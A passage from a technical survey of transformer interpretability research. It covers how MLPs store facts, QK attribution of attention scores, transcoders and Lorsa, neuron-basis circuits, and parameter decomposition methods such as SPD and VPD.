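1. For each value, find the output direction that best separates it from all other values.
2. Multiply these directions by a random matrix to compress each into a short list of numbers. The length of the list only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.
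3. Build a layer of neurons that turns each key into its list. Half of the weights are random, and the rest come from solving a system of linear equations.
4. Use the random matrix again to expand the list into a full output vector.

The second step saves most of the weights, because the layer has to produce only a few numbers per fact instead of a whole vector. The number of weights needed also depends on how tightly the values cluster. Dugan and colleagues measure this by $\rho$, the smallest margin by which the best output directions separate a value from the other values. Their MLP needs a number of weights proportional to $F\log V/\rho^2$.

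Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. It passes each key through two random matrices $A$ and $G$, multiplies the results entry by entry, and stores the facts in a linear associative memory on top:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx, \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

Because of the multiplication, the overlap of two keys is approximately squared, as with $p = 2$ above. For random keys and values, the right answer leads by at least

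$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The lead stays positive if $md$ grows in proportion to $F \log F$, which is also how the theoretical minimum grows.

| Construction | Weights needed for F facts | Compared with a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² | About 20 times as many |
| Garcia and colleagues | F log F | 6 to 10 times as many |

The theory gives only the rate of growth, so both constructions can match it and still use more weights than necessary. Trained MLPs are clearly more efficient, and neither paper fully explains why. (The last entry in the table is for a variant of Garcia and colleagues' method that fits all the matrices to the facts by least squares.)

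Garcia and colleagues also prove that an MLP can be written as an associative memory over a set of stored examples, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. The theorem applies to every MLP for which this correction exists, whether or not the MLP stores facts, so it isn't evidence that training builds memories like theirs.

### Using a constructed memory in a transformer

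To test whether a transformer can use such an MLP, Dugan and colleagues put one into a one-layer transformer, froze the MLP's weights and trained the rest. The transformer had to find a single key among junk tokens and output its value. It could have stored the answers in its attention weights instead, so they swapped in an MLP with different facts and did no further training. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time.

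This required removing the residual connections, freezing the normalisation before the MLP, fixing the value and output matrices of attention so that they pass vectors through unchanged, and making the transformer and the MLP share embeddings. The MLPs that held the most facts also tended to be harder to use, because their outputs changed too sharply with small changes in the input.

Garcia and colleagues explain that attention mixes some of the junk tokens into the key, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong input and needs more than a bare lead to absorb the error. Within a transformer, the best of their constructed MLPs needed at most three times as many weights as trained ones.

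They also tried editing facts by replacing the whole MLP, using artificial sentences about books and authors. After they changed 10% of the facts, a newly trained MLP scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing success, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. Perplexity on the other words rose by only 2%. But they had trained this transformer around a frozen MLP that contained only the facts. The MLP layers of an ordinary model do many other things, so nobody could replace one in this way.

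### How training shapes recall

A model with room for a fact may not learn to store it or look it up. Nichani and colleagues analysed the training of a simplified attention model on their subject-and-relation task. The model went through a stage they call "hallucination", in which it gave the range of answers that fit the relation, whatever the subject. At that stage, a question about any country's capital would get the same mixture of capitals.

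*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model learns to use facts it already stores. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model must infer that the relation is nationality and then recall Curie's. The paper uses a one-layer transformer whose frozen MLP takes any two of a subject, a relation and an answer and returns the third. Fine-tuning changes only how much attention each position receives. The model outputs the relation first, then the answer.

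Suppose attention gives shares $a_1$ and $b_1$ to Einstein and Germany, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ to Newton and England. The MLP squares its inputs, so the evidence for a relation depends on products of these shares. The correct relation gets $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$. A confusing relation that links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany gets $a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$. The difference is

$$(a_1 - a_2)(b_1 - b_2)$$

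In the simplest case, with three subjects, fine-tuning first gives all four tokens equal shares, so the difference is zero and the model can't distinguish the two relations until a small random change breaks the tie. It then learns to give one pair larger shares, equal for both tokens in the pair. With shares of 0.3 for Einstein and Germany and 0.2 for Newton and England, the difference is 0.01 in favour of the correct relation.

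Huang and colleagues proved that the number of training examples needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough. The result makes it plausible that a little fine-tuning can give a model access to facts it already stores. However, the proof depends on training data that names the relation and on an MLP they constructed, although the same attention pattern appeared when they trained the MLP instead.

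### Ordinary text

Models trained on ordinary text probably also store information roughly in proportion to their number of parameters, since this pattern appeared with both biographies and random tokens. The constructed MLPs only show what weights could do. Nobody has found either construction in a trained language model, and the transformers in these tests had one layer, whereas recall in real models often needs several.

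The exact ratios are also less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. They extrapolate from models less than a tenth of that size and assume that each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless biographies, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with a special token, similar to a domain name at the start of a web page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

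Ordinary text also has patterns that a model can learn instead of memorising each passage. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text with duplicates removed, and counted only the information a model held about its training passages beyond what a stronger reference model could predict. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then fell. Predictions on new text began to improve only once the dataset held more information than the model could store. With the largest datasets, the models completed unseen passages word for word about as often as passages from training, so a model can reproduce a passage exactly without having stored it.

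## Explaining attention through learned features

The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues can explain why a head attends to a token only in terms of features that someone thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn features from the model's activations. Researchers can use these features to break down an attention score without first guessing what the head responds to.

### Attribution graphs

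Researchers first used these dictionaries mainly to explain MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show the steps by which a model reaches one prediction on one prompt. The nodes are the tokens, the active features and the output logits, and each edge measures how much one node directly contributes to another.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

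$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates that layer's MLP output. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of their test prompts.

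To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as extra nodes, so that the output matches exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values recorded on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. For a route through a single head, the edge is

$$a_s \cdot A_{ij} \cdot (e_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_s)$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $d_s$ is the direction it writes and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. If the source has strength 2, the head's attention share is 0.9 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the edge is 0.9. A full edge adds up all such routes.

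The attention share enters this formula as a fixed number, so the graph doesn't show why it was 0.9 rather than 0.1. Sometimes the reason for that share is the whole explanation of the model's output. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the attribution graph has strong direct edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit. But the graph leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which makes this a case of induction. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this omission could count as a step backwards, since earlier methods could find such matches in a two-layer model.

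### Expanding the attention score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with a method they call QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, which gives

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m + r_i, \qquad r_i = \beta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_m(i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, $\beta$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Let $W = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ be the head's QK circuit. Substituting the sum for both the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ gives

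$$x_i^{\top} W x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; d_m^{\top} W d_n + \sum_m f_m(i)\; d_m^{\top} W r_j + \sum_n f_n(j)\; r_i^{\top} W d_n + r_i^{\top} W r_j$$

The first sum contains one term for every pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The other terms involve the bias or the error. All the terms add up to exactly the attention score before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

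Normalisation before the head complicates this slightly, and Kamath and colleagues treat it as linear. Rotary position encoding requires a further adjustment.

Here is the expansion for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", with invented features and numbers:

| Query side (strength) | Key side (strength) | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
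| "Aunt" (2) | "first name" (1) | 2 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bias | "first name" (1) | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All other terms | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

If the exponentiated scores of all other positions add up to 10, "Sally" gets 90% of the attention. Without the first term, its score would be 1.5 and it would get 31%.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A large model has many heads, so researchers also need to know which ones to expand. In a graph built on transcoders, two connected features can be many layers apart. If each of ten layers can pass the information through one of 32 heads or leave it in the residual stream, there are 33¹⁰ possible routes between the two features, more than a quadrillion.

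Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers, so that information can pass through at most one head per edge. The contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s)\, A^h_{ij}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions in the autoencoder. The loadings of all heads in the layer add up to the part of the edge that passes through attention. If three heads have loadings of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first carries 60% of it.

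The graph no longer uses transcoders in place of the MLP layers, so edges through an MLP layer are only linear approximations and may not hold far from the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". QK attribution showed two influences on these heads' attention scores. One favours any name, and the other favours the names of aunts and uncles.

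To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads' QK circuits read them. They left the values that the heads copied unchanged. After this change, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

The researchers had to change between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate for the changes, which is called self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. The test is therefore good evidence that these features drive attention across the group of heads, but it doesn't establish how much any one head contributes.

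The graph also includes the earlier step where a head moves information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head does this by position. In Haiku, the largest terms paired "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". But the title is also the previous token in this prompt, and Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the effect of position, so the example cannot show whether the head relies on position or on these features.

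An attention score can be the sum of several feature matches. Suppose a prompt introduces an aunt called Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary". The "Mary" features at the final token match features at "Sue" that mark it as the token after "Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features at the two positions also match each other. Interactions between the two kinds of features are weak, so these heads make at least two separate comparisons.

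### Multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, offering (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". The original attribution graph traced this answer to features for "B" and for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model chose among the options.

QK attribution showed that the heads responsible attend to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The query-side bias favours these features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. This tendency is stronger when features at the final position indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer.

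This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that option. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this further because most of the input from other tokens came from autoencoder error.

### Heads that check a statement

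Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

In both cases, the "banana" token supplied much the same features, but different heads carried them. One set, called concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another, called discordance heads, does so when they don't. The pair of features for "banana" and "yellow" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair for "banana" and "red" does the opposite.

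Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could flip the answer. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by detecting that one number is five more than another. The weights are consistent with this account, since the eigenvalues of the QK circuits are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads.

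### Rhymes and relevant content

All of these findings come from prompts chosen in advance. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to apply the same expansion to heads on ordinary text. One of these heads, in a middle layer, performs induction on sounds. In a poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before.

The largest term pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". As in literal induction, the OV half copies the token, so the head reads a newline and promotes a newline. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. The usual score for detecting induction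 heads misses such cases because it counts only identical tokens.

Luger and colleagues also examined one of the heads that pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, its OV circuit always copied content from wherever the head attended. Its QK circuit matched features for content the model had marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The content could be the right option, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue.

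These cases use entirely different features, so the head might do many separate jobs that only look alike. To test this, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for features that ended up near it. They found other features that mark relevance. These are nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close to it. For the year-matching behaviour of the line-width head, by contrast, the closest features were all about years.

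The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, broad job. But they have checked only a handful of examples, and they have no description of that job precise enough to test on the others.

### What autoencoders revised in a known circuit

QK attribution explains the scores of the model's existing heads. If heads perform several functions or share functions with one another, it might be better to divide the attention layer into simpler units. The easiest way is to train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 small.

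Such autoencoders refined the account of GPT-2's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit relies on a signal about where the repeated name first occurred, but had not determined how the model represents that position. Of the three most important features in the layer 5 autoencoder, two were active on a repeated name that had first appeared before "and", and the third on one that had first appeared after it.

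Researchers then tested this without the autoencoder. They changed all the names, added filler text before and between them, and kept only the order of the repeated name and "and". They then replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from the altered prompts. This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", patching preserved about 43%. The position signal therefore depends mostly on "and", not on absolute position or distance.

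Analyzing the features also changed the explanation of what the S-inhibition heads do. If the repeated name comes after "and", these heads reduce the name movers' attention to it, as Wang and colleagues described. If it comes before "and", they instead increase attention to the other name. This is consistent with Franco and colleagues, who later found that the circuit differs with the order of the names.

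The autoencoders were not good enough to redo the whole circuit. Substituting their reconstructions worked well in layers 1 to 6, but in layers 0, 7 and 8 it clearly reduced the logit difference.

### Learned units of attention

An autoencoder on the output sees what a layer writes only after the heads have moved it. A multi-token transcoder also learns which heads move each feature. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results, compute the output at position $i$ as

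$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h c_{mh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, g_m(x_j)$$

where $g_m(x_j)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at the source, $d_m$ is the direction it writes, and $c_{mh}$ is a learned number for how much it uses the pattern of head $h$. The numbers $c_{mh}$ are the same for every text.

They trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Some features performed induction and relied mainly on known induction heads. One feature attended to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

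Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that models spread single behaviours across heads. The evidence is indirect, since a transcoder with more freedom to combine patterns may fit better for other reasons.

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they can't explain them. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a complete replacement for the attention layer, which they call Lorsa. It has far more heads than the original, and each one reads a single number from the stream and writes along a single direction:

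$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ contribute. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time.

On the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In an automated test on the smaller Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

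| Method | Source of the attention pattern | Does it help explain the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the attention output | The model's heads, in a mixture that varies with the prompt | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the model's own patterns | No |
| Lorsa | New QK circuits, each shared by a group of learned heads | Partly |

Lorsa only partly explains attention through learned features because its QK circuits are as wide as the original ones. Accuracy dropped when He and colleagues made the circuits narrower, so they kept the full width and saved parameters by having 128 heads share each circuit in Llama and 64 in Pythia. Heads that share a circuit may not make sense individually. Most Lorsa heads were also never active, and He and colleagues found none that worked together across layers as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

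Jermyn and colleagues encountered a similar problem using a different approach. They tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of one query feature and one key feature, but could not do so accurately with a reasonable number of active pairs. Both results suggest that attention to a given position often depends on many directions at once.

### Why one behaviour becomes many features

In all three methods, a feature writes along only one direction. This helps with a head like the line-width head, whose unrelated behaviours can become separate features, but it also separates behaviours that belong together.

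Copying is the clearest case. Suppose an OV circuit copies vectors in two dimensions unchanged, so it is the identity matrix. A learned unit can only compute $w_o w_v^{\top}$, which sends every input to a multiple of $w_o$. It takes two units to copy both dimensions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

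An induction head that copies across 64 dimensions needs 64 Lorsa heads to represent it. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found separate Lorsa heads for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Luger and colleagues think it may be better to treat such a family as one behaviour whose output spans many dimensions.

It is not obvious how wide the units should be. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads each feature used, and found that the group sizes varied smoothly. They had expected a gap between many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying.

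### Scores without competition

QK attribution explains a score, but softmax turns scores into attention by comparing them. In the "Sally" table above, the score of 4.5 gives a share of 90% only because the exponentiated scores of the other positions add up to 10. If they added up to 900, the share would be 9%, even though the list of features would be the same.

Researchers can also run the method on the competing tokens, and it returns negative terms. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter, so someone has to look through them. A reader who looked only at the winning token could easily misread the head behind the "Ivory Coast" example.

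### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder can match a model's outputs without following the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows this on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer does the two comparisons and the second combines them.

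A cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly, so the resulting graph shows one step instead of the network's two. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

The penalty that keeps features sparse encourages this shortcut during training. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the length of all its output vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined length of only 3, the square root of nine. Nine separate features would each be penalized for a length of 1. The total penalty is therefore lower when one early feature does the work of several later ones.

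The evidence from real language models is suggestive. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two types also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". With the cross-layer transcoder, the prediction looked like pure memorisation from the tokens. The separate transcoders also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had the same kind of effect on an invented licence, so the model probably uses them, but nobody knows its true circuit.

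Ameisen and colleagues warned that a transcoder might not share the model's mechanisms. When they altered features, the effects one layer later pointed in a similar direction in the transcoder version and the original model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew in later layers. The graphs of Kamath and colleagues are less exposed to this particular shortcut because their edges connect only adjacent layers.

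### Neurons as an alternative

Another ICML paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether explaining MLP layers requires a learned dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Setting all other neurons to their averages left the model's preference for the right verb form nearly intact, while setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller.

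Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP layer's output vector instead of its neurons. The entries of that vector have no special meaning, and circuits built from them were about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues also estimated each neuron's importance with a better method, which needs one backward pass and treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the given input.

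They then repeated a well-known case study, in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

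Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids reconstruction error. However, the tests covered fairly simple tasks, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their method also freezes the attention patterns, so a neuron circuit for "Aunt Sally" would have the same gap as the original attribution graph. It would show information moving from "Sally" to the final position but not explain why a head attended to "Sally".

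## Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weight matrices into simpler parts and looks for the few parts needed for each input. It treats attention and MLP matrices in the same way. A transcoder, by contrast, only imitates an MLP layer and can reach the same output by different steps.

### Parts that read and write one direction

A parameter decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts (one column times one row), which researchers call subcomponents:

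$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent computations in superposition.

An SVD is a sum of this kind too, but with its directions at right angles to one another. An invented example shows why that matters. Let $W$ have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and suppose that the only inputs it ever receives are (2, 1), which stands for "cat", and (1, 2), which stands for "car". The table compares two ways to split $W$:

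| Part | Rows of the part | Output for "cat" | Output for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1), (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0), (−1, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Singular part 1 | (1.5, −1.5), (−1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Singular part 2 | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

A and B add up to $W$, as do the two singular parts. Only A affects the output for "cat" and only B affects the output for "car", whereas both singular parts affect both outputs. A and B are the better split only because of which inputs occur, so a method can't find them from the four numbers in $W$ alone and has to run the model on data. SVD also can't return more than two parts for a 2×2 matrix, however many features share the two dimensions.

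### From attributions to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains how APD worked and why it was hard to use. Each APD component was a full set of weights for the model. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, added up the top $k$, and trained that sum to reproduce the model's output. Further penalties made all the components add up to the original weights and kept each one close to low rank.

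A thousand such components take as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. Researchers also had to choose $k$ in advance, without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, and APD gave correct results only for a narrow range of settings. The gradient estimates could be badly wrong, as they can be in attribution patching.

The stochastic version (SPD) replaces the full-size components with rank-one parts of single matrices and needs neither $k$ nor gradient attributions. A small network for each part predicts how much of the part can be removed on a given input. Training then removes parts by random amounts within the predicted limits and penalises any change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network they tried, including some that APD could hardly decompose.

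Work on language models revealed a problem with this approach. Random removal tests typical combinations of parts, so a decomposition can pass even if removing certain rare combinations would ruin the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators addressed this by searching during training for the combinations that damage the output most. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

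### Masks and losses in VPD

VPD gives each part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position of every text. The importance limits how much of the part a mask $m_c$ may remove:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in full, while a part with importance 0 can be scaled by any number from 0 to 1 and the model's predictions should hardly change. For "cat" in the example above, A has importance 1 and B has importance 0, and the output is (3, 0) whatever the mask on B. Halving the second singular part would change the output to (2.25, −0.75), so neither singular part can have importance 0.

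Another transformer, with eight layers, predicts the importances. It reads the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once, including those at later positions in the text. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study, which suggests that deciding which parts an input needs is difficult.

The parts and this network train together on five losses:

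| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions when every $r_c$ is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser picks the $r_c$ to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | High importances, so that few parts count as needed |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that many positions need |
| Weight difference | The gap between $W$ and the sum of its parts |

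Whatever gap remains becomes one extra part per matrix. It always has importance 0, so the model should also work without it.

The frequency loss separates computations that would otherwise share a part. If two unrelated computations write the same direction $u$, their sum is $u(v_A + v_B)^{\top}$, which still has rank one, and the importance loss does not favor splitting it. The frequency penalty for a part needed at $s$ positions grows like $s\log_2(1+s)$, slightly faster than $s$. One part needed at eight positions has a penalty of 25.4, while two parts needed at four positions each have a combined penalty of 18.6.

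### Why every combination must be removable

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output, but a worthless decomposition can pass it. For each training text, someone could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text by itself, and mark it as needed only for that text. They could then add one more part, never marked as needed, to make the sum equal $W$. This decomposition is a lookup table of the training data, and someone could build it without looking inside the model. It fails a test that allows the parts for other texts to stay switched on, because they interfere with the part that should be acting alone.

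The weaker test also misses parts that cancel each other out. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing only one would change it by 5. VPD has to count both parts as needed.

The strict test is also useful in practice, because it lets researchers combine explanations of single texts into explanations of wider behaviour. Suppose 40 parts account for one text and 60 for another. If the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, a model containing only those two sets handles both texts.

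Applied as strictly as possible, though, the requirement excludes reasonable decompositions. For example, 100 idle circuits might each add a little noise to some quantity, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise sums to zero, but an optimiser that removes only the negative contributions raises the total by 5. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the optimiser use the same $r_c$ for every text in a batch, so that it can't easily exploit noise in a single text. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

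### A four-layer language model

The researchers trained a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, and gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 of these were still alive at the end, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. On average, a position needed 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

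The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
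| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages look much worse than the losses because a model improves slowly late in training, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in training compute. Still, keeping only the parts that VPD marks as needed gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. For comparison, an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training.

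The adversarial results are less reassuring. Searching for harmful masks moved the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would move them by at most 10.8 nats, so removing some sets of supposedly unneeded parts does more damage than replacing the predictions with a uniform guess. Some of this damage may come from the search exploiting noise, which the strict test invites, but the researchers think a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

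Another test varied the number of parts VPD started with. It ended with 6,500 to 7,000 parts (by a somewhat stricter count) whether it started with half the usual number or four times as many. The transcoders trained for comparison used nearly every feature available. Enlarging a transcoder's dictionary tends to split general features into narrower ones.

Even when the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves can differ between runs. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole rank-one parts, compared with 0.01 before training. It was about 0.5 for the read and write directions taken separately, and 0.81 for features from ordinary per-layer transcoders. The researchers doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They may be right, but that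 makes it harder to treat any particular part as a mechanism that the model has, since another run might divide the same weights differently.

### The comparison with transcoders

In a reconstruction test that replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But those transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures.

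When the transcoders also trained on the final predictions, VPD no longer outperformed them. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. Those transcoders had trained with every layer reading the original residual stream. When each layer instead received a stream containing the errors of earlier replacements, they raised the loss by roughly 3. VPD's increase stayed in the same range in both settings, and also when the researchers replaced one layer at a time.

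This supports VPD more as an explanation than as a compressed copy, because a transcoder that worked like the original layer would not depend so heavily on the conditions it was trained under. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one example that did not belong with the others, VPD's parts were also about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored.

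### One behaviour, several heads

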